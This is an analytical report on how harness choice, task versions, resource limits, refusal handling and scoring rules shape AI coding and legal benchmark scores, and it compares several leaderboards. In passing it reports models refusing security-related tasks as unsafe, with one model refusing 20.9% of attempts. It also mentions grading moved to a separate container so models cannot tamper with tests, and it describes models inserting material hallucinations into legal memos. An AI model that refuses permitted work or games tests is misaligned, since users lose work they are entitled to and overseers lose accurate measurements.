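FrontierHarness changed only the harness. It ran Kimi K3 on software tasks in nine harnesses, one of them in four versions, for a total of 12 configurations. Each configuration had 30 trials and started from a copy of the same machine. Codex had the highest pass rate, at 66.7%, and OpenCode and Hermes tied for the lowest, at 50.0%. Claude Code reached 63.3%, and Kimi Code, made by the model's developer, reached 56.7%.

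Codex passed 20 trials, and the two lowest-scoring harnesses passed 15 each. The 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 81% for Codex and 33% to 67% for OpenCode, one of the lowest two. The difference of 16.7 points has a standard error of 12.5 points.

The 12 results are closer together than chance alone would normally put them if the trials were independent. If every configuration had a true pass rate of 58%, the average here, and ran 30 independent trials, the rates would typically have a standard deviation of 9 points. The observed standard deviation is 5.2 points, probably because all the configurations faced the same tasks, some of which Kimi K3 almost always passes and others it almost always fails.

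A paired analysis would account for this, but five extra passes are still very few. If each trial was a different task, the best case for Codex is that it passed everything OpenCode passed and five tasks more. Even then, if the two harnesses were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same harness in one comparison out of 16. A reader therefore can't use the ranking to choose a harness for its pass rate.

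Runta, which sells a service for running agents, organized the test and ran every trial on its own machines. Its website invites readers to test their own harness there and offers $100 in credits. Runta has no obvious reason to favor Codex over OpenCode, but it benefits if customers believe they should test their choice of harness.

FrontierHarness reports a median cost per task of $1.05 for Exo Harness, $3.47 for Codex and $18.34 for Claude Code. For successful tasks alone, Claude Code's median was only $0.29, so its failures must have been very expensive.

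Part of the difference in cost between harnesses comes from caching, which lets a model's host reuse text it has already processed and charge less for it. Claude Code had the lowest rate of reuse in successful runs, 67.8%, and Codex had one of the highest, 88.0%. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* also found that a low rate of reuse made other companies' open models cost far more in Claude Code than in Terminus-2.

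Other studies also find that the harness affects cost more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that the harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest of those gaps was clearly different from zero. On HAL's web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and scored two points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in another, which cost $1,577, though the models differed as well as the harnesses.

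This makes the difference between GPT 5.5's two costs on Vibe Code Bench, $16.66 and $3.63, easier to believe than the difference between its scores. But each cost is for a whole configuration, and if Codex used a lower effort setting, that would account for some of the saving.

### Shared harness or native agent

A shared harness isolates the model, so a developer can't raise a weaker model's score by building better software around it. This matters to companies that build their own product and want to be able to change the model inside it, since they won't be using Codex or Claude Code. Many models also have no agent of their own.

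A shared harness is also easier to keep constant. Native agents change so often that Yao and colleagues used Codex 0.145, FrontierHarness used 0.148, and Li and colleagues used 0.150. A leaderboard of native agents would have to rerun its older models regularly, or it would compare new versions of the agents with old ones.

The argument for testing models in their native agents is that people use them that way. A programmer who pays for Codex gets OpenAI's model with tools that OpenAI chose for it, so a score in OpenHands measures a setup this person doesn't use. Likewise, when Kimi K3 fails a run because of the OpenHands editor, the lower score isn't relevant to someone who uses Kimi Code. If developers increasingly train models together with their agents, testing a model without its agent will become more artificial.

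The evidence does not establish that either shared harnesses or native agents are better in general. Four of Vals's five comparisons between the two favored the shared harness, but uncertain effort settings weaken all of them as evidence about the software. Stronger models in Harness-Bench depended less on the harness, which supports using a shared one to find large differences between models. However, changing the harness can reverse a lead of a few points.

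The shared harnesses also differ greatly from one benchmark to another. Vals gives models a single tool on SWE-bench and more than thirty on Vibe Code Bench, though models mostly use four of them. A model that is good with the command line may do relatively better on SWE-bench for reasons unrelated to fixing bugs.

Several researchers want results to be labelled with more than the model's name. Vats and Golev propose comparing pairs of model and harness, since the pair determines the cost, the waiting time and how much a programmer has to supervise. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper, goes further and argues that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. The average scores in Harness-Bench don't support that as a general rule, because they differed less between most of the harnesses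 than between the models. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical study of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found the model and the harness about equally important.

The case for disclosure holds whichever effect is larger. Vals already prints the harness beside each score, and Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex to its own SWE-bench software in February 2026, so Epoch can run a model with or without them. A full label would also need the harness version and the effort setting. Readers could then at least tell whether GPT 5.5 ran at the same reasoning effort in Codex as in OpenHands.

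## Terminal-Bench: the same benchmark on several boards and in several versions

Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete tasks through the command line. Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead the project, which has its own official leaderboard. Vals also runs the benchmark, as does Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models independently of their developers. Readers can therefore compare a Vals score with other testers' scores for the same model on the same tasks.

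### Tasks, tests and Terminus 2

Each task comes with a written instruction, a set of tests and a container, which is an isolated environment with the files and programs the task needs. In one task, the container holds Yelp reviews, and the model has to train a text classifier on them. The classifier must reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews held back for the test, and its file must be under 150 MB and have the right name and location.

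The tests check only the final state of the container, so the model can choose its own method. It gets credit only if every test passes, so a classifier with an accuracy of 0.61 gets none if the task requires more. A person has written a working solution for each task, which shows that the task is possible.

Some agents, such as Claude Code, could run only certain models, so Terminal-Bench's first release included Terminus, a harness designed to work with any model. Terminus gives the model a single tool, a terminal session to which it sends keystrokes. This simple design was meant to avoid favouring one company's models.

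Vals used the next version, Terminus 2, for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. This harness requires replies in JSON, and when a reply doesn't comply, it sends a warning and tries again, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). A formatting mistake therefore takes up some of the model's time but doesn't necessarily make it fail the task.

### From version 1.0 to version 4.1

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by a data company that contributes to the benchmark, lists the versions up to 4.0:

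| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks fixed |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, more varied tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 fixed |
| 4.1 | Autumn 2026 | 66 | Updated tests |

When version 2.0 came out, every model scored below 65%, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced it. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that nine tasks relied on outside software or data that had since changed, and eight allowed too little memory, processing power or time for at least one valid approach. In other tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. One asked for a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

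Version 2.1 corrected these faults, which had made models look weaker than they were. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on the two versions and found that scores rose by up to 12 points. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order).

Version 3.0 was a new test, with tasks that include designing computer chips, writing formal proofs and producing engineering drawings. Models can use the internet freely but are told not to look for solutions to the task. When a model finishes, the harness copies its files to a separate container for grading, which makes it harder for the model to cheat by tampering with the tests.

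For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks because the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused them, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The team also gave every task an eight-hour time limit.

These are official scores for five models that the makers tested on all three recent versions:

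| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The harder tasks in version 3.0 separated the strongest models better. Terminal-Bench noted at the release that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and 12.7 points on version 3.0.

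Fable 5 then gained 10.7 points on version 4.0, far more than the other four. Removing eight tasks can explain less than half of the gain. Fable 5's earlier score of 33.8% on 74 tasks is equivalent to solving 25 of them. Even if it had failed all eight of the removed tasks, its score would have risen only 4.1 points, to 37.9% (25 of 66). At least 6.6 points must therefore come from the repaired tasks, the new limits or chance.

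### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Since version 4.0, the three parts of a version number have told testers what to do with their old results:

- A change in the first number means **rerun**. The makers have changed something the model works with, such as the tasks, instructions, tools or memory, so old attempts no longer count.
- A change in the second number means **regrade**. Only the tests have changed, so testers can apply the new ones to the files they saved.
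- A change in the third number means **reuse**. The makers have changed something like the documentation, and the old scores still stand.

Version 4.1 is a regrade of 4.0, with the same 66 tasks and updated tests. Claude Opus 5.5's official score rose from 64.8% to 65.8%. The earlier change from 2.0 to 2.1 altered instructions and resources, so under the current versioning rule it would have needed a new major version number.

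Vals numbers versions of its own benchmarks differently from Terminal-Bench. Version 1.1.1 of Vibe Code Bench was a regrade, which Terminal-Bench's makers would have numbered 1.2.0. A reader who applies Terminal-Bench's rule could wrongly assume that scores from 1.1 and 1.1.1 are interchangeable.

As with Finance Agent, a trend line through the major versions would mislead. The best score on Vals's boards was 73.2% on version 2.0 in June 2026, 87.6% on version 2.1 in October and 65.2% on version 4.0 in November. Opus 5.5 got the last two scores, so the 22-point drop comes from the change of test.

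A fair trend needs old and new models run on the same version, which usually means rerunning the old ones. Adding a fixed number of points to the newer scores would not work, because the drop between versions differs by model. From version 2.1 to 3.0, Fable 5's score fell 50.0 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's fell 61.4, so a correction that suited one would be wrong for the other by 11.4 points.

### GPT 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on version 2.1

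Version 2.1 has another example of a lead that reverses with the harness. The official Terminal-Bench board gives these scores:

| Harness | GPT 5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native agent (Codex or Claude Code) | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | GPT 5.5 by 0.3 points |
| Terminus 2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | Fable 5 by 2.2 points |

The makers run each model five times on each of the 89 tasks, or 445 attempts per model. GPT 5.5 leads by about one attempt in the native agents, and Fable 5 leads by about ten in Terminus 2.

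Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes the margins on that version's board as 95% confidence intervals. If the same is true here, the margin for the difference between the native agents is √(2.2² + 2.0²), or about 3.0 points, and for the difference in Terminus 2 it is about 3.3 points. Neither lead is large enough to show which model is better. The reversal could also be chance, since the gap moved by 2.5 points, with a margin of about 4.5.

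The scores do show that GPT 5.5 performed better in Codex than in Terminus 2, by 5.2 points with a margin of 3.3. Five of the six models that the makers tested both ways scored higher in their native agents. The exception, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 8.1 points lower in Google's Gemini CLI. The effect of using Terminus 2 instead of a native agent therefore varies by model.

Vals tested some of the same combinations:

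| Model | Terminus 2, official | Terminus 2, Vals AI | Native agent, official | Native agent, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 80.5% | 83.1% | – |
| GPT 5.5 | 78.2% | 76.4% | 83.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.8% | 70.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.7% | – |

With Terminus 2, the two testers' scores differ by at most 2.7 points, and by 1.5 on average. This is good evidence that Vals ran the shared harness correctly and that its Terminus 2 scores are close to what another careful tester would get.

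The native-agent scores differ widely between Vals and the official board. GPT 5.5 scored 26.1 points lower in Vals's Codex run than in the official one, and Opus 4.8 scored 9.2 points lower in Claude Code. Chance can't explain a 26-point gap, and Codex can't be the whole reason, because the official Codex run got the best score on the official board. Something about Vals's setup or settings must have lowered GPT 5.5's score.

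Vals also ran GPT 5.5 in Factory, where it scored the same 57.3%. This may be because neither agent worked in some of the containers. When the makers first released the benchmark, they warned that agents installed inside a container would fail in environments that didn't allow the installation. A low effort setting could also explain the score. Either way, the result casts doubt on Vals's other comparisons between harnesses, most of which favoured the shared harness over the native agent.

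Developers' own figures widen the range. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's score for GPT 5.5 as 88.0%, while Anthropic's figures for the same model, run in mini-SWE-agent, are about 81% to 83%. GPT 5.5's published scores on version 2.1 therefore range from 57.3% to 88.0%.

Gemini 4 Argon's version 2.1 score on Vals's board is also suspicious, but for a different reason. The model scored 57.7% on version 2.1, in 43rd place, and 57.6% on the much harder version 4.0. A model that can solve that many of the newer tasks should do far better on the older ones, as Opus 5.5 did. Argon probably lost points on 2.1 for reasons other than ability, such as the shorter time limits or badly formatted replies.

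### Version 4.0 on three boards

The three testers ran version 4.0 under different conditions. The details for Artificial Analysis come mainly from its methods description, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| | Official board | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Native agent for 18 of 23 models listed by Snorkel AI | Not shown on the Vals Index; Terminus 2 for earlier versions | Not shown beside the scores |
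| Attempts per task | 5 | Apparently 3 | 3 |
| Time limit | 8 hours | 8 hours unless Vals changed it | 8 hours unless the company changed it |
| Reasoning effort | Usually the highest setting | Varies by model | Shown beside the model's name |
| Refusals | Among the main remaining errors | Not shown on the Vals Index | Fallback model for some Claude results on version 2.1 |

Vals AI doesn't state on its index how many attempts a model gets at each task, but the scores are consistent with three. With three attempts at each of 66 tasks, a model's score must be a multiple of 1/198, and every version 4.0 score among the 15 leading models on the index matches such a multiple.

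Repeated attempts matter because agents' results vary a lot. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single run's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has far fewer tasks, so a single run would be even less reliable.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has a score on all three boards, and the leading Claude models make a useful comparison:

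| Model | Official board | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 65.2% | Outside the top three |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 64.1% | Outside the top three |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.9% | 63.6% | 67.2% |

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. If it lists Opus 5.5, that score is at most 64.1%. Someone choosing the best model for command-line work would pick Opus 5.5 from the official board and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Artificial Analysis.

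Chance could account for much of the differences between boards. The official margins of error for models near 60% are about 3 points, and they would be about 4 with three attempts per task instead of five. The margin of error for a difference between the official board and Artificial Analysis is then about 5 points. Kimi's gap of 6.3 points is slightly larger, so a difference in harness or settings probably contributed. The 3.6-point gap between Vals and Artificial Analysis could be due to chance alone.

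Vals's scores are also fairly close to the official board's for other models. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.6% in Vals's test and 58.2% in the official one, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55.1% and 58.2%. Although the two models tie on the official board, the full run cost about $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol.

Epoch AI publishes a fourth board, which copies the official results for version 2.0 and so isn't an independent check. It lists only the best-scoring agent for each model. That tends to favour models tested with many agents, since the best of ten results is likely to include more luck than the best of two. Epoch also notes that some agents set or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways a tester can't see or correct, so the effort label on a board may not fully describe the effort used.

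### Refusals and fallback models

Some command-line tasks involve computer security, and models may refuse them as unsafe. As on Vibe Code Bench, the score then depends on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 72 of the other 90. It scores 72% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the tester leaves them out. If a fallback model takes over the refused attempts and succeeds in six, the score is 78%, but six of those percentage points come from the fallback model.

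This matters most for Anthropic's Fable models. R&D World reports that Anthropic scored Fable 5 at 84.3% on version 2.1, with safety refusals on 20.9% of attempts. If every refusal had counted as a failure, the score couldn't have been higher than 79.1%, so some refused attempts must have earned credit, presumably because another model finished them.

Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* puts Fable 5.1 first with 91.4% and labels the result "Default Fallback". The next-highest score from another model is GPT-6 Astra's 89.9%. Vals ranks GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1, with 87.3% to 85.0%. Fable 5.1 scored 6.4 points lower at Vals than at Artificial Analysis, while GPT-6 Astra scored 2.6 points lower. This pattern would appear if Vals treated refusals more strictly or ran Fable at a lower effort setting.

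The higher score is more relevant to a company whose software will also switch to a fallback model when a model refuses. If a refusal would leave the work undone, the company should count it as a failure.

### Memory, processing power and time

The computer that runs a task can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on version 2.0 didn't match the official board, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

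Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a strict limit, and shut down any container that exceeded it. For example, if a task had 4 GB of memory and installing a program briefly required 5 GB, the attempt ended. The official board's sandbox provider allowed containers to exceed the limit briefly.

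To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness and on the same tasks under six resource settings. The strictest allowed exactly the recommended amounts (1×), and the most generous had no limit.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

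Here p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the limits had no effect. Between 1× and 3×, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate didn't clearly improve, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between 3× and no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the model use methods that wouldn't have worked under the tighter limits, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

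One task requires a Bayesian network, a statistical representation of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any solution code. Others implement the mathematics themselves, which needs much less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but the limit affects which models solve the task.

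Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in several Claude models but varied in size. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory. Five times the normal amount raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect was smaller, as one would expect, because SWE-bench tasks need less memory.

Time limits can have a similar effect, since a slow reply from the model's host uses up time the model could have spent working. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, possibly because the servers were busier at some hours, though they didn't measure this. Vals and other outside testers can't easily reserve servers for their tests, as a developer can, so their scores could be slightly lower than the developers' even when everything else is the same.

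The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. Leading models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still does sometimes, and it also exceeds its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its official run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team hadn't turned on a setting that allows up to 128,000 output tokens, which may partly explain Sonnet 5's result of 12.4%.

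Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented their resource limits and used the same ones. This advice applies most directly to comparisons between boards. For example, the 2.7-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro's official score and its Vals score could come from differences between the servers alone.

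## Legal benchmarks and legal products: when the companies tested take part

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, wrote one of the two legal benchmarks in the Vals Index. Vals has also compared Harvey's product with competing products in a study that vendors could choose to join or leave. In both cases, companies with a commercial interest in the results helped decide what Vals measured or published.

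### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) on May 6, 2026. Each task imitates work that a law firm partner would give an associate (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). The model receives an instruction, averaging about 50 words, and a set of files on the client's matter. It has to work out which files are relevant and produce a finished document.

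In one task, a client wants to buy a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. The partner asks for a memo on change-of-control clauses, which can give the other party to a contract new rights when the company changes owner. The files include eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter, such as an annual report. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion is that the memo mentions that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale, and another is that it calculates the total financial exposure.

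LAB uses all-pass scoring, so a memo that meets 56 of its 57 criteria gets no credit. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal.

The first release had 1,250 public tasks with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra added 500 tasks in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (2026). The scores below come mainly from a separate private set of 120 tasks.

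### Three implementations

Harvey, Vals and Artificial Analysis each run LAB differently:

| | Harvey, May 2026 | Vals, HLAB-Vals-1.1 | Artificial Analysis, LAB-AA v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Private set, apparently the same size | 120 private tasks | 120 private tasks |
| Harness | Harvey's own | Harvey's, with changes by Vals | Stirrup, its own harness |
| Tools | Reading, searching, editing and running code | Six tools, plus instructions and scripts for Word, Excel and PowerPoint | One code-execution tool in v1.0 |
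| Judges | Models from several families, averaged | GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged |
| Credit for a task | Only if every criterion passes | Only if every criterion passes | Only if every criterion passes and there is no material hallucination |

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) describes several changes Vals made to stop runs from failing for technical reasons. For example, its harness shortens a conversation that gets too long for the model, where Harvey's would have failed. Vals also found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, so they couldn't tell which contract text a model had inserted or deleted. Vals fixed this, and Harvey's own code now includes the fix.

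*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) says Artificial Analysis requires a document to have exactly the name specified, while Harvey accepts a near match. A good memo saved under a slightly wrong name could therefore fail Artificial Analysis' check but pass Harvey's.

The harness can greatly affect a small model's score. In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Writeup*, a harness designed for legal work raised the share of criteria that Qwen3.5-9B met from 40.29% to 69.14% without further training.

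Models scored low in Harvey's early tests. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1% for GPT-5.5. None of these models is on Vals's current board, but other testers got similar results. Claude Fable 5 scored 13.3% in Harvey's run, according to a company post listed on Backlist's *@harvey* (2026), and 14.2% in Artificial Analysis's first version of the test, a difference of about one task. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports 14.4% for Fable 5 and 8.7% for Opus 4.7 on the public tasks.

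The current versions by Vals and Artificial Analysis agree less well. The table uses the highest effort setting that Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* lists for each model:

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
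| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Wonder leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 7.5 points at Vals and trails it by 5 at Artificial Analysis. The most likely reason is that Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, which is a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's models rarely make such errors, and their scores differ by at most 1.5 points between the two leaderboards. Wonder, Wonder Full and Grok 4.7 make them often and lose about half their scores.

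A rough calculation supports this. If a model's hallucinations fall on tasks at random, with an average of h per task, the share of tasks without any is e^(−h). For Wonder, that share is e^(−0.89), or 41%. Multiplying it by Wonder's Vals score gives 9.8%, close to the 10.0% that Artificial Analysis found. The same method predicts 12.6% for Wonder Full and 8.7% for Grok 4.7, also close to their actual scores. It fails for Qwen 4 Max, for which it predicts about 15%, and for Fable 5.2, which scored higher at Artificial Analysis despite its hallucinations. Chance and differences in harness, effort, judges or refusals probably affected those two results.

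LAB's criteria mostly concern what a document should contain, so an invented fact elsewhere in it may not lower the score on Vals's board. Among the 15 leading entries at Artificial Analysis, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria, 96.0%, and also had the most material hallucinations, 1.68 per task. A law firm that used only Vals's board would not see that hallucination rate.

### Why the leading models score 5% to 27%

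The 15 leading models on the Vals Index score between 5.0% and 27.1% on LAB. Gemini 4 Argon, which has the highest score, meets 96.3% of the criteria, but a task has about 60 criteria and a model must meet all of them to pass. If Argon had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass a 60-criterion task 0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 10% of the time, and it would need a 98.9% chance to pass half the tasks. Its real score is higher than 10%, probably because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

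Claude Opus 4.8's results on two legal benchmarks show how rubric length affects scores. On Vals's Legal Research Bench, which averages 9.4 criteria per question, it scored 85.4% with partial credit and 42.9% when an answer had to meet every criterion. On the first version of LAB-AA, it met 91.1% of criteria but passed only 7.5% of tasks.

The scoring rule therefore accounts for most of the gap between these scores and 100%. With partial credit, all eight models for which Vals gives both figures would score between 94.6% and 96.3%, and the benchmark would look almost saturated. The models might still not be ready to work unsupervised, since a missed criterion can be a formatting choice or a risk that should stop the deal. The all-pass rule penalizes both equally, unlike Finance Agent's dealbreaker rule.

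All-pass scoring also magnifies faults in the rubric or the judging. Before version 1.1, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect document with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Neither board includes human lawyers, so they don't show how close to 100% a good associate would get.

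The rule applies to all the models, so it can't explain their order. Fable 5.2 leads the Vals Index but ranks 37th of 44 on LAB, 22 points behind Argon. On 120 tasks, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can't plausibly explain that gap. Chance could explain the order of the top five models, which are less than 4 points apart.

*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that benchmarks such as LAB treat legal work as right or wrong even though lawyers may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. This is a serious problem for a rubric that covers severity ratings and recommendations, because one disputed criterion can fail a memo that many partners would accept.

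### Legal Research Bench

Vals avoided some of that problem in Legal Research Bench by choosing questions with answers objective enough for lawyers to agree on. As a result, the benchmark leaves out strategy, negotiation and advice to clients. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 413 questions on US law, which 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed. Each question took them about four hours.

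The model has tools much like Finance Agent's, but it searches court opinions instead of company filings. It has three hours to submit an answer. The answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion and every link it cites is valid. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but cited at least one invalid link.

Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models, which scored between 12.6% and 42.9%, or between 68% and 86% with partial credit. On 29.5% of questions, models missed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria, which cover points such as the central legal conclusion. Models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities, and 29.9% of the rest. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon had reached 56.3%.

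The paper reports how well the judge agrees with experts, which the description of Finance Agent v2 does not. Three attorneys and three candidate judges graded 341 rubric items from 45 answers. Vals chose GPT-5.4 as the judge. It agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of items, while pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4%.

This comparison favors the judge, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's. With three attorneys, 83.4% agreement between pairs means each attorney agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average, although that majority includes the attorney's own vote. On whether a whole answer passed, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.9% for attorneys. The judge is therefore roughly as consistent as an attorney, at least on these 15 questions.

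### The 2025 studies of legal products

Law firms usually buy a finished product rather than a model, and Vals published two studies of such products in 2025:

| | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Harvey Assistant, CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters), Vincent AI (vLex), Oliver (Vecflow) | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT |
| Withdrew | Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | Vincent AI |
| Work | Seven kinds of task, including redlining and summarizing documents | 200 research questions on US law |
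| Lawyers | Supplied by Cognia | Supplied by a US law firm |

For the February study, Vals did not know which product had produced each answer when it used its own software to compare the answers with reference answers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The lawyers whose work Vals used as a baseline came from Cognia, according to LegalTechTalk.

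Vendors chose which tasks to enter. News You Can Use (2025) reports that Harvey entered six of the seven, came first in five and beat the lawyers in four. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* gives Harvey's best score as 94.8%, for answering questions about documents. Harvey and the lawyers both scored 80.2% on putting events in chronological order. CoCounsel entered four tasks and had the best score for summarizing documents, 77.2%. Averaging each product's scores wouldn't be a fair way to compare them, since each vendor could leave out tasks its product did badly.

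LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from everything except legal research after Vals had written the report, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Vals held back the legal research results for a separate study.

The largest companies were missing from that study when it appeared in October. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis hadn't opted in, and vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also noted that the market leaders were absent.

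In July 2025, Vals sent each product every question once, with no follow-up. The lawyers received the same instructions and worked without generative AI, as Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) explains. All four products did better than the lawyers. Counsel Stack came first, but Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four were within four points of each other. A score near 75% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gaps were too small to rank the products reliably. The results suggest that specialized products had only a small advantage over ChatGPT on these questions.

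### What a product score measures

A product's score depends on its model and on the vendor's databases, search and prompts, which can matter more than the difference between two good models. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the tools on Legal Research Bench, all-pass scores fell by 22.5 points on average, and Opus 4.8 dropped from 42.9% to 8.7%.

LAB-AA also includes a specialized system and its general counterpart. Astra for Law 6.2 scored 20.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.0%, both at maximum effort. For a buyer choosing between them, the overall difference matters more than its cause. Astra for Law apparently comes with its own legal search index, but LAB tasks supply all the necessary documents, so the gain may have come from legal training or better prompts instead.

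A product's score can also go out of date while its name stays the same, because the vendor can replace the model inside it or route different jobs to different models. Allens (2025), an Australian law firm, left legal products out of its own benchmark of language models partly for this reason. It also thought that single prompts might not show such products at their best. That limitation applies to Vals's October study too, since a lawyer could ask one of these products to check a doubtful case or narrow an answer.

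### The conflict of interest

Some of the companies that Vals ranks may also be its customers, which could tempt it to favour them or withhold results that would embarrass them. Developers can also give testers early or special access. Artificial Analysis marks one model on its LAB chart, apparently Wonder Full, as having no public API, so Meta must have arranged for Artificial Analysis to test it. A tester that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

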